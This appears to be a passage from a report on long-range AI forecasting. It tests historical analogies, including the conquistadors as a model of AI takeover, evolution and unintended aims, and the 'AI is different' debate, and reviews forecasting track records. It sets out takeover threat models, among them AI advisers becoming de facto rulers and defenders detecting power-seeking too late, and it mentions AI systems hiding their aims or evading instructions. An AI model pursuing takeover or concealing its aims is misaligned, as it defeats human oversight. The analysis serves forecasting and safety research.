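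Khosrowi points out that these researchers had an advantage. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed cancer, so the question was whether one had caused the other. Predicting the effect of something that has not happened yet is harder. In a country that has never had free bed nets, there are no statistics on what people there do with them. Researchers can still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net, though residents may misjudge themselves or have reasons to mislead. An AI takeover has not happened either, so the evidence for forecasts of one has to come from testing separate links in the mechanism.

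A forecast based on a correct mechanism can still be wrong if another mechanism also operates in the new case. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells through a receptor. The outer part of this receptor is identical in humans and in the monkeys used for testing, and the monkeys tolerated the drug. Researchers then gave six volunteers a five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe for monkeys, and all six became dangerously ill. This was probably because one type of human immune cell has the receptor and the equivalent monkey cell doesn't.

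A mechanism can also explain away a failure. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it largely gave up on it. Akira Endo, its discoverer, found that rat livers responded by making more of the enzyme that the drug blocks. This suggested that compactin would work in species without this response, and it did work in dogs and monkeys. Without those tests, it would have been hard to tell whether his explanation was right or just an excuse.

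### What the conquests show about small forces

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquests to answer the claim that nothing can take over the world unless it is stronger than the rest of the world combined. If the same rule held for empires, Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso should all have failed. Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men against an empire of several million people. Pizarro entered Inca territory with 168 men. Afonso usually had about a thousand, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

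In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes takeover as a diplomatic process. A conqueror gets people to obey by looking like a better choice than rival rulers and by beating those rivals in battle. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a small force can grow.

The details of the cases fit this mechanism well. Cortés made his final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage and gave orders through him for months. But the importance of allies weakens the comparison with a lone AI. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall argues that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part. On that view, the fall of Tenochtitlan is weaker evidence of what 500 people can do.

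#### Technology and cunning

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology was only slightly better, and that they also needed skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier expeditions. Critics have disputed both parts of this explanation.

A reader quoted Devereaux, who judged that Native American armies were thousands of years behind in military technology. He thought any one of steel, horses, ocean-going ships, disciplined formations or disease would probably have given almost any Old World farming society an overwhelming advantage. If so, the American conquests are no evidence that a small lead is enough to conquer a society. Kokotajlo replied that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping them out several times.

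As for cunning, the news site ICT reports Restall's view that the Aztecs were accomplished diplomats, and that disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel defeated them. Jason Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* argues that military innovation contributed little to European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. It gives more weight to local allies, and most of all to Europeans' deference to powerful states. A review of his book, StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, notes that Europeans in Asia and Africa mostly held small coastal footholds. Afonso's ports were footholds of this kind, so his success shows that a small force can dominate a trade route, which is much less than ruling an empire.

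#### Disease

Matthew Barnett, another reader, argued that disease was the main cause. By one estimate, smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Incas within a few years. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a 90 percent loss would have changed the lesson only from "a small force can take a region 10,000 times its size" to "1,000 times its size". Barnett answered that when a society loses nine-tenths of its people, its chain of command collapses, so it loses far more than nine-tenths of its power.

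The order of events helps show how much disease mattered. Smallpox reached the Aztecs after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and found allies, so he got a long way without it, though he may have needed it to win. In Peru the epidemic came first and set off the civil war, so we can't separate the effect of disease from that of Spanish skill there. Kokotajlo also suggested looking at Europe after the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of the population. If small groups of outsiders often seized power there, disease probably matters a great deal, but he predicted that they mostly did not.

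He also tested his explanation by making predictions, in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He was 80 percent sure he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease, and he did. He was 65 percent sure that the Aztecs would turn out to be worse at diplomacy, but found the answer unclear. He also learned that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before his own conquest. Making predictions first is better than explaining the cases afterwards, but he judged the results himself, and readers objected that his criteria were vague and the book out of date.

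#### Checking the conditions for AI

Kokotajlo's mechanism needs at least four conditions.

| Condition | In the conquests | What to check for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer has an advantage that the other side cannot copy in time. | The Aztecs never quite mastered pikes, which could have stopped the Spanish cavalry. | Will the people defending against an AI have others that are just as capable? |
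| Some people expect to gain by helping the newcomer. | The Tlaxcalans wanted to overthrow the Aztecs. | Would companies or governments give an AI power in order to beat their rivals? |
| The defenders recognise the danger too late. | The Incas let Pizarro through their defences to meet the emperor. | Can people detect an AI that is seeking power while they can still stop it? |
| The newcomer wants control. | Cortés set out to conquer an empire. | Does training produce AI systems with such aims? |

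A forecaster who agrees with Barnett should add a fifth condition, that some disaster has already crippled the defenders.

Comparative process tracing can help researchers decide where to look first. Kokotajlo imagines that a faction with AI advisers wins a war and the advisers then become the real rulers. In every version of that story, people at some point follow an AI's instructions against the wishes of their own institutions. Researchers can look for small examples of this long before any takeover. Such examples would support the condition about allies. Their absence would be weaker evidence against it, because later systems may be more persuasive.

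The conquests provide no evidence about the last condition, because nobody had trained Cortés to serve the Aztecs.

### Human evolution as a single case

People who expect AI systems to develop unintended aims often cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving offspring, but it gave people desires for things like sex and sweet food, which led to offspring in the conditions of the time, rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Now people use contraception and artificial sweeteners. Similarly, developers who reward an AI for good behaviour might end up with a system that wants something else that coincided with good behaviour during training.

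Evolution is also the usual precedent for a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in AI abilities. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes this argument and then disputes it. The argument is that evolution slowly produced human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could supply them. Training might likewise produce something inside an AI that gains abilities much faster than training supplies them.

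Pope objects that the human leap had a special cause. Other animals learn a great deal during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and each generation passes on only slight genetic changes. Human culture removed this obstacle. AI training doesn't face it, because training stores what the system learns in the system itself.

The same difference affects the argument about aims. Evolution shaped people's genes, and each person's desires then developed through experience. Developers, by contrast, adjust the AI system itself, and they can inspect its behaviour and change the training if they dislike the result.

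*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far in concluding that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI. If forecasters could use only precedents whose mechanism applies directly to AI, they would have to discard nearly every reference class. Pope's contrast between humans and other animals is also too sharp, since young chimpanzees and songbirds learn from their elders too.

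Pope is right to ask what caused the leap and whether AI training has the same cause. But even if it doesn't, a leap could happen in another way, for example if AI systems took over AI research. Evolution is only one case, so it supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims, but not that it usually does. It is now mainly useful for suggesting experiments. In one, researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the far right anyway. The problem can therefore occur outside evolution, though we can learn little from a simple game about how often it would affect advanced systems.

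### Building a model from several partial analogues

If no single precedent is close enough, a forecaster can take different parts of the answer from different precedents. Currie describes how palaeontologists did this for *Thylacosmilus*, an extinct South American predator. It looked like a sabre-toothed cat but was more closely related to marsupials, and its bite seems to have been oddly weak for a large predator.

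No living or extinct animal was a good match, so researchers used several:

- Much older sabre-toothed animals helped to show what such teeth are for.
- Panthers showed how a typical cat bites, as a contrast.
- Bears suggested how a skull can make up for weak jaw muscles.
- Marmosets suggested how a skull can cope with a very wide gape.

The researchers concluded that *Thylacosmilus* drove its teeth in mainly with its neck muscles. Currie calls their method the "exquisite corpse", after a game in which each player draws one part of a figure. The method works when the combination of features is unique but each feature also occurs elsewhere.

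A forecaster could use the conquests to model how a newcomer gains allies, computer worms to model how software spreads, and electrification to model how slowly organisations adapt. Each part of the model needs its own evidence, and so do the connections between the parts. For example, an AI that could spread like a worm might not need allies, so the part based on Cortés would not apply. The forecaster should also include counterexamples, such as the many computer worms that people contained.

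The philosopher Edouard Machery objected to Currie's plan to use this method on the history of science. He said that historians have nothing like the well-tested theories, such as biomechanics, that palaeontologists rely on. Currie replied that these theories supply only part of the support and need adjusting for each animal. Machery's objection is more serious for AI forecasts. Palaeontologists could check their model against the fossils of *Thylacosmilus* itself, but forecasters can check theirs only against today's AI systems, which may differ from those of 2075.

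### Warning signs

A mechanism provides no support if it would fit any outcome. Equal death rates among the two water companies' customers would have counted heavily against Snow's claim that contaminated water spread cholera. Explaining a victory by the winner's "cunning" is much less safe, because a historian can infer cunning from the victory itself as easily as from evidence of capability.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar charge against predictions of AI catastrophe, and complain that there is no standard argument for critics to answer. One reader objected that it was unfair to insist on empirical evidence. Theoretical arguments can be good, but the people who make them still have to follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone puts the chance that an AI has dangerous aims at 20 percent, and thinks it would misbehave in a test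 50 percent of the time if it has them and 25 percent of the time if it does not. Misbehaviour should raise their estimate to 33 percent, and good behaviour should lower it to 14 percent. Nobody can consistently treat misbehaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as equally strong evidence that the AI is hiding something. Likewise, someone who expects slow change cannot consistently count slow adoption in their favour and dismiss fast adoption as a fad.

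It is also a bad sign if the forecaster found the mechanism only after choosing the analogy. Kokotajlo had already picked his three conquests when he proposed cunning as the mechanism, which he called a "non-expert guess about the missing factor". If a forecaster considers ten possible explanations, each with an independent 20 percent chance of fitting three cases by luck, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent.

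A mechanism suggested by a few cases needs testing on cases that played no part in suggesting it. If conquerors win by exploiting divisions, a divided people should be easy to conquer. Asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve expeditions that found little and starved, but these are a poor test because they met no empire to conquer. The Maya are a better test. One of Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that they were already fragmented, yet the Spaniards had much less success with them. Perhaps the Maya were harder to conquer because they had no hated emperor to overthrow and no single capital to seize. But that explanation also came after the fact, so it needs testing on another divided society.

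## Testing whether lessons from the past carry over to AI

If historians tested Kokotajlo's mechanism on many more divided societies and it passed, they would have a well-supported claim about the past. A forecaster would still have to decide how much of that claim applies to AI, and some of the historians' methods are hard to use on events that have not happened yet.

### Where historical methods fit AI poorly

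Historians know how things turned out, which helps them decide which earlier events to study. As Gilman explains in *Thinking Historically about the Future*, nobody can write about Paris in 1789 without knowing that the Terror came four years later. If people have lost control of AI by 2075, historians may study how companies in 2026 handed decisions over to it, but if people have kept control, historians may study the safety tests of 2026 instead. Today's forecaster does not know which outcome to explain, and so has to study both the handovers and the tests.

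Forgetting that the same forces can work differently in different places can make one path look like the only one. American modernisation theorists of the 1950s and 1960s identified the forces they thought had shaped the modern West, and expected those forces to take every other country to the same destination. Gilman, who wrote a book about these theorists, thinks their fatal error was to assume that the forces would work the same way everywhere, regardless of people's choices or chance events.

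Forecasters also have to wait much longer for their results. When the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, historians could check claims they had been making for decades. Nobody can check a forecast for 2060 until 2060, and by then the people who relied on it will have made their decisions.

AI systems change while researchers study them, unlike historical cases such as the Inca empire of 1532. In May, FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting agents, published an analysis of mistakes made by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. By August it had tested two newer versions, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anyone who wants to use the analysis now has to find out whether the newer models make the same mistakes.

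AI companies also hold many of the key records and seldom publish a full list of their internal tests, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has reported all its results or only the best ones. Suppose a company reports ten tests in which its model behaved well. If the model misbehaves a fifth of the time and the company ran only those ten tests, the chance of ten good results was about 11 percent. But if the company ran fifty tests and reported the best ten, ten good results were almost certain even at that rate of misbehaviour.

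Finally, a forecast can change what people do. Karl Marx predicted that workers would overthrow capitalism, starting in the most advanced economies. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, points out that capitalists could read Marx too, learn the weaknesses of their system and fix them. He gives no evidence that they did, though Bismarck introduced social insurance in Germany partly to weaken the socialist movement. A convincing forecast of an AI disaster might lead governments to prevent it, which would make a good forecaster look wrong. It might also convince companies to race their rivals to powerful AI, which could make the disaster more likely. Forecasters should therefore say what response they are assuming.

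### Predicting what the archives will show

Historians can at least test their judgment without waiting decades. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that historians write down what they expect unseen documents to show, then check their predictions against the documents.

Their first reason is that historians already make such predictions, often without noticing. Britain owed the United States large debts from the First World War. At least one historian concluded that the debts had effectively stopped being an issue by 1940, because Churchill and Roosevelt had formed a close relationship. He had no direct evidence for this, so his conclusion was a prediction about what the missing documents would contain. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades, and Britain still has not paid them.

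Writing the prediction down first also guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterwards that one knew the outcome all along. It also lets rival camps agree in advance on what evidence would count for or against each of them. The political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth did something like this in 2000, when they listed what further Soviet documents should show if their explanation of the Soviet retreat at the end of the Cold War was right.

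Gill and colleagues describe four ways to test historians' predictions. Historians can add a paragraph of predictions to an article, publish a list of predictions before they visit an archive, or check predictions they find in other people's books. They can also hold a tournament using documents that the organisers have but the participants have not seen. The participants learn the context, predict what the documents contain and say how confident they are, and the organisers score the predictions.

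Gill and colleagues argue that nobody will know whether history is too unpredictable for retrodiction to work until somebody tries it. That is fair, but they report no retrodiction results. In the tournaments they cite, experts forecast future events, and most did poorly. A retrodiction tournament might show that historians do no better than chance, which would also be worth knowing because many AI forecasts rely on historians' judgment.

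Kokotajlo's predictions about the conquistadors were an informal version of this kind of test, but their main weakness was that he graded them himself. A tournament would solve that problem, and two opposing camps could complete one in a weekend. Suppose organisers collected accounts of 20 little-known, independent encounters between unequal societies. One camp expects the weaker side to have lost control in 75 percent of them, and the other expects 50 percent. If the weaker side lost control in 15, that result would be about 14 times as probable on the first view as on the second (1.5^15 × 0.5^5).

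#### Borrowing the method for AI

AI researchers could use the same method on existing records that few people have seen. Before an auditor opens a company's incident logs, people who expect AI to be dangerous and people who do not could each predict how often the company's models evaded instructions. Companies could also set release dates for their records, as public archives do. The British National Archives keep many government papers closed for twenty years, but historians usually know which papers exist and often when they will be released.

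Researchers already test AI forecasters on the recent past, which they call pastcasting. Epoch AI's page *BTF-3* describes a FutureSearch benchmark in which AI agents forecast 1,907 questions whose answers are already known. The agents do their research in a frozen copy of the internet, so they cannot look up the answers. However, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that a test built from prediction markets can cover only events that the markets listed. Events that nobody thought to ask about are therefore missing, and over several decades those may be the most important ones.

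To test forecasts over past decades, researchers would need a forecaster who knows nothing about those decades. People cannot forget the Second World War, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern language model to ignore later knowledge does not reliably work either. Researchers can instead train a model only on old text. One such model, Talkie, was trained on English-language text published before 1930. Its developers avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages because those tools can insert present-day facts into old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) suggests using models like this for retrospective forecasting.

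This could produce scores for fifty-year forecasts immediately, but they would need careful interpretation. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the years 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models trained only on historical text were much worse than commercial ones at writing their own answers, so a bad forecast from such a model might mean that the model was weak rather than that the century was hard to predict. The questions would also be far from independent, because a single event such as the Second World War would affect the answers to hundreds of them.

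### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

Karl Popper thought that the growth of knowledge makes long-range forecasts of history impossible, however good the archives are. McDonough sets out his argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
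4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So the search for laws that reveal the future of society is misguided.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step, which he defends by saying that we cannot know today what we will only know tomorrow. For example, anyone in 1900 who could have written down how a transistor works would already have discovered it. Critics of long-range forecasting still use the argument. Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* uses it against longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future.

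The transistor example is convincing, but it concerns the content of a discovery. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make one. It also makes the more basic objection that it is true by definition that we lack future knowledge, because Popper defines it as knowledge we do not have yet. The definition does not establish how much of this knowledge there will be, or whether it will change the outcome someone is forecasting. A person who cannot know everything important about the future may still know something about it.

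Russell and Norvig correctly forecast that a chess program would overtake Kasparov in 1997, and they did not need to know how its programmers would do it.

Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it does not rule out forecasting a broad capability that could come about in many ways. Suppose eight research groups are trying to give AI some new ability by different methods, and each has an independent 25 percent chance of succeeding within twenty years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75^8, or 90 percent, so a forecaster could be confident that the ability will arrive without being able to describe any of the discoveries involved. But if all eight methods need the same missing idea, and that idea has a 25 percent chance of being found, the ability has a 25 percent chance too. Popper's argument is therefore a good reason for doubt when a forecast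 depends on one discovery.

Forecasts about AI can also go wrong by misjudging how knowledge will grow. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he could not foresee how much farming would improve. Malthus expected food production to grow by only a constant amount in each period, which was itself a forecast about the growth of knowledge, and it was wrong. Pessimists who assume that nobody will find a reliable way to control advanced AI could be making the same mistake, while optimists who assume that researchers will find one in time are relying on a discovery that nobody has made.

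#### Eclipses and revolutions

Popper also argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Human society is none of these. He accepted conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", but thought a trend could not support an unconditional one, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change.

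Popper's requirement is reasonable for predictions as exact as those of eclipses, but too strict for estimates of probability. Insurers do well in a constantly changing society as long as they keep updating their rates. The bound on natural extinction is unusually secure partly because many natural hazards, such as asteroids, have not become more frequent over human history. AI forecasters lack this advantage, so they should follow Popper's advice and state their conditions, such as "if companies keep increasing the computing power they use for training". A government planning for 2060 will also need to know how likely those conditions are.

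### "AI is different"

People who worry about AI often respond to a reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. According to *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, most arguments for catastrophic risk depend on this premise. The essay gives three examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. The reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable than enslaved people were, and its goals more alien.
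- Neither humans nor chimpanzees single-mindedly pursue one goal, so there is no reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do it.
- A shortage of computing hardware limits how fast AI can improve itself. The reply is that a smarter system would find a way around the shortage.

The essay objects that these replies rely on an idea of what intelligence could do, and nobody has observed it doing any of this. Whatever precedent a sceptic offers, the imagined system can differ enough that the precedent doesn't apply. Nothing today's AI does can refute the claim either, because the claim is about a later system. According to the essay, this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1 percent or at 50 percent.

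The essay adds that arguments of this kind have a poor record. Before the Russian Revolution, rival factions argued about questions such as whether Russia would follow universal laws of development. None anticipated what many economists now consider more important, such as the way markets use knowledge scattered among millions of people. Scholars also still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives. The essay concludes that armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should do even worse.

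The objection is fair against the claim that enough intelligence can overcome every obstacle. But the Russian factions are only one case, and the essay uses them because they failed. The slavery example rests on a confusion between explaining and predicting. Scientists can predict that flu will peak in winter even though they still debate why it does.

There is now some evidence about the third example too. The essay describes current systems as showing no recursive self-improvement, but METR's investigation suggests that Anthropic's own AI is already speeding up the company's research. This is not yet a runaway loop, but it is the kind of observation that, according to the essay, could not count as evidence about the premise.

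One commenter defended reasoning from concepts, arguing that there is often nothing better. The commenter thought the history of other technologies was a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all intellectual work, because electricity and television had no comparable way to do that. This seems right, because a base rate is informative only if the past cases could have produced the outcome in question. The safety record of ploughs, for example, is no evidence about whether a machine can learn to deceive people.

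A second reply came from a commenter that described itself as an autonomous AI agent and admitted having a stake in the matter. It argued that if the essay is right that nobody can be sure AI is different from enslaved populations, then nobody can be sure AI is similar to them either. Putting AI into a reference class would therefore need as much justification as taking it out. The agent also argued that wide uncertainty about such high stakes calls for caution, but that how much depends on the downsides of being cautious.

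### Following a pattern after its cause has gone

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and trust a precedent too much. In FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, Dan Schwarz describes three forecasts in which AI agents relied on a past pattern that no longer held.

In 2025 the Council of the European Union amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September. An agent gave a 95 percent chance of another amendment between 15 October and the end of the year, and gave the same figure when Schwarz's team ran it again. The Council made no amendment in that period. The September changes had been a complete overhaul before a legal deadline in October, leaving little to do. The agent had found all this in its research and noted that the overhaul might reduce the need for further action, but decided that a pause would contradict the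 established pattern.

The second forecast was about Argentina's currency, which had fallen 6.5 percent in five days. The agent gave an 85 percent chance that the fall would reach 8 percent by the end of the year. It treated a panic before an election as a steady trend. The peso rose about 10 percent the day after the vote and ended the year about 5 percent down.

In the third case, the agent gave only a 25 percent chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, because no mayoral election there had done so since 2001. About 2.2 million people voted. The earlier races had been uncompetitive, but this one was competitive, and turnout in the primary had already matched that of recent general elections.

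These cases cannot show how common the mistake is. Schwarz was looking through failed forecasts, so he would not have seen the many times an agent followed a pattern and was right. Like a historian, he also knew the results when he judged which patterns had broken. He says he has seen this mistake more often than its opposite, but gives no count. The sanctions case is the most convincing, because the agent had written down the reason for doubt before anyone knew the outcome.

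The agent could have avoided the mistake simply by averaging its forecasts for the different possibilities, weighted by how likely each possibility was. Suppose it had believed that another amendment was 95 percent likely if the cause of the earlier ones was still operating, and 10 percent likely if it was not. If it gave each possibility a 50 percent chance, its forecast should have been 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 10, or about 53 percent.

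Whether the cause of a pattern will last matters much more over long horizons. A cause with a 3 percent chance of ending in any year will very probably survive until next year, but its chance of surviving the 49 years to the end of 2075 is only 0.97^49, or 22 percent. Even if the yearly chance of ending is 1 percent, its chance of surviving that long is 61 percent. A forecaster who extends a historical pattern to 2075 therefore needs a good reason to think that its cause will last.

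### A rule for claiming an exception

Forecasters need a way to reject precedents that no longer apply without giving themselves permission to reject all of them. Anyone who claims that AI is an exception should do three things:

1. Name the difference between AI and the past cases.
2. Say how it changes the forecast, in which direction and roughly by how much.
3. Name a sign that would show whether the difference is having that effect, and say when it should appear.

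The table applies the rule to exceptions that make AI look more dangerous, less dangerous or simply faster to spread.

| Past pattern | Claimed difference | Effect on the forecast | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has improved at a fairly steady rate. | AI systems can do AI research. | Progress speeds up sharply. | Within a few years, companies improve their AI ever faster without hiring more researchers. |
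| Factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. | Most offices can use AI without new machinery. | AI spreads faster than electricity did. | Within a few years of buying AI, most firms have reorganised their work around it. |
| More capable newcomers have sometimes taken control. | People train AI systems and can test them first. | Loss of control becomes less likely. | As models become more capable, staff still find most of the faults that colleagues have deliberately hidden in them. |

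AI Futures Project's claim about a self-improvement loop does well by this standard. The group names the difference, predicts a large jump in capability and gives a period of two to ten years. But it also predicts that the resulting models will make its opponents' calculations of AI's limits irrelevant. Without more detail, someone could use that prediction to dismiss almost any objection to the forecast.

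Some real differences, such as an AI successfully hiding its aims, may show no sign until it is too late. A forecaster can still include such a possibility, but should give it a probability and report the forecast with and without it. The agent's point about symmetry applies here too. Anyone who puts AI in the same class as empires or electricity should name the shared feature and explain how it produces the outcome.

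### What carries over

Source criticism, the historian's habit of asking who made a record, why and with what information, works just as well on AI. In *Fireside Friday* (2021), Devereaux uses it against Peter Turchin, one of the researchers behind the study of moralising gods, who looks for general laws of history in large datasets. Turchin claims to measure how the number of elites grew in ancient societies, including Rome. Devereaux replies that estimates of the population of Roman Italy run from about 5 million to three or four times that. The only figure for the size of the top class in the Roman census is from 225 BC, and the historian Polybius, who reported it some eighty years later, may have added it up wrongly. Nobody could detect a modest rise in the number of elites from such records. A reader of an AI company's test results should ask similar questions, such as who chose the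 tasks, how many attempts the model had and whether it had seen the answers in training.

Searching for counterexamples also carries over to AI. Devereaux's counterexample is Chinggis Khan, who united the Eurasian steppe in the early thirteenth century. The horses, weapons and political divisions that made his conquests possible had existed for about two thousand years, but nobody had done it before. A law based on those conditions alone would have predicted such an empire many times over. His case refutes the idea that the right conditions are enough, though not the claim that such conquerors are possible but rare. Similarly, airlines count against the claim that competition always makes companies neglect safety, because they have competed hard for decades while flying has become much safer.

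Devereaux thinks general laws of history fail because people are not interchangeable, so one unusual person can alter everything. This lesson needs changing for AI, because copies of a model are nearly interchangeable. That does not necessarily make their behaviour easier to predict, since a million copies share the same quirks, whereas the quirks of a million different people partly cancel out. A single undetected fault in a model could therefore matter as much as one unusual person, such as Chinggis Khan.

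The history of how technologies spread is probably the most useful precedent, because the organisations that adopt AI are much like those that adopted computers. They have to retrain staff, rewrite contracts and satisfy regulators. Past delays are good evidence about AI as long as people do this work, but they will become weaker evidence as AI systems take it over, for example by rewriting a company's old software. Forecasters should therefore keep checking who is doing the work.

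## Checking how well forecasts across decades have done

Counting cases, extending trends and testing a mechanism don't show whether forecasts made this way turn out to be right decades later. The record of past forecasts would help us judge how much to trust a careful new one, but hardly anyone has gone back to check it.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose staff have to make long-range forecasts about their own grants. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concludes that we can learn very little from past forecasts of ten years or more, largely because of how people wrote them down.

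Many of the forecasts were too vague to check clearly. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Another from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" to be running by 1991. The early internet made this true if thousands of users are enough, but the forecast was decades too early if it takes billions. Some forecasts were precise, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, when the real figure was about 370. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the two sources that researchers found had no figures for exactly that year.

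Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50 percent sure of each, but far too confident if they were 90 percent sure. There was usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extension of the trend, so nobody can tell whether the successful forecasts were difficult. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

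People who argue about long-range forecasting therefore tend to list examples, with believers citing predictions that look prescient and skeptics citing embarrassing failures. Like the four failed denials of new technology, these lists don't show how often forecasters are right.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

The best exception is a small study by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. It scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. Some forecasters specialised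 in these subjects and the rest were well-educated generalists.

The main measure was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Generalists | Always predicting no change |
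|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52 and 13 percent. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006.

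The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is much firmer than the political science of why borders move. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Accuracy fell with time, and the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of the fall is less worrying because more things change in 25 years than in five, which makes everyone's score worse, even that of someone who always predicts no change. After five years, the border forecasters' error was 60 percent of the error from always predicting no change, and after 25 years it was 65 percent, so their advantage over this simple rule hardly shrank.

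#### Why slow change helps the forecaster

Tetlock and colleagues wanted the forecasters to have a chance of success, so they chose these subjects as ones where 5 to 25 percent of cases change over 25 years. Only 12 percent of the nuclear questions and 23 percent of the border questions ended in a change, so a forecaster could do well by predicting no change except in a few unstable cases. There was also plenty of warning in those cases, since a weapons programme takes years and is hard to hide completely.

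AI is much harder to forecast over decades. Its abilities change within months, so a forecaster who expected no change would have done very badly. The study is better evidence about forecasts of slow-moving matters, such as which governments will be able to regulate AI in 2050, than about forecasts of what AI will be able to do by then.

The study is also very small. Its comparison between specialists and generalists on nuclear weapons used 126 combinations of country, starting year and period, but only three countries changed status, two of them in the same month. Pakistan and North Korea count towards both the 1988 and the 1997 results. Most participants rushed through the nuclear questions in about an hour. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, and 65 percent of all answers in the study were zero. The results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead,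 but they cannot show how often such forecasts succeed.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 25 years. On average, the nuclear specialists put it at 11 percent and the others at 18 percent. No nuclear weapons were used in combat, so the specialists scored better. But they had given that outcome an 89 percent chance and the others had given it 82 percent, a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. If nuclear weapons had been used, the others would have scored better.

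### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in earlier short-range tournaments. Both groups answered questions about the next few years and the rest of the century.

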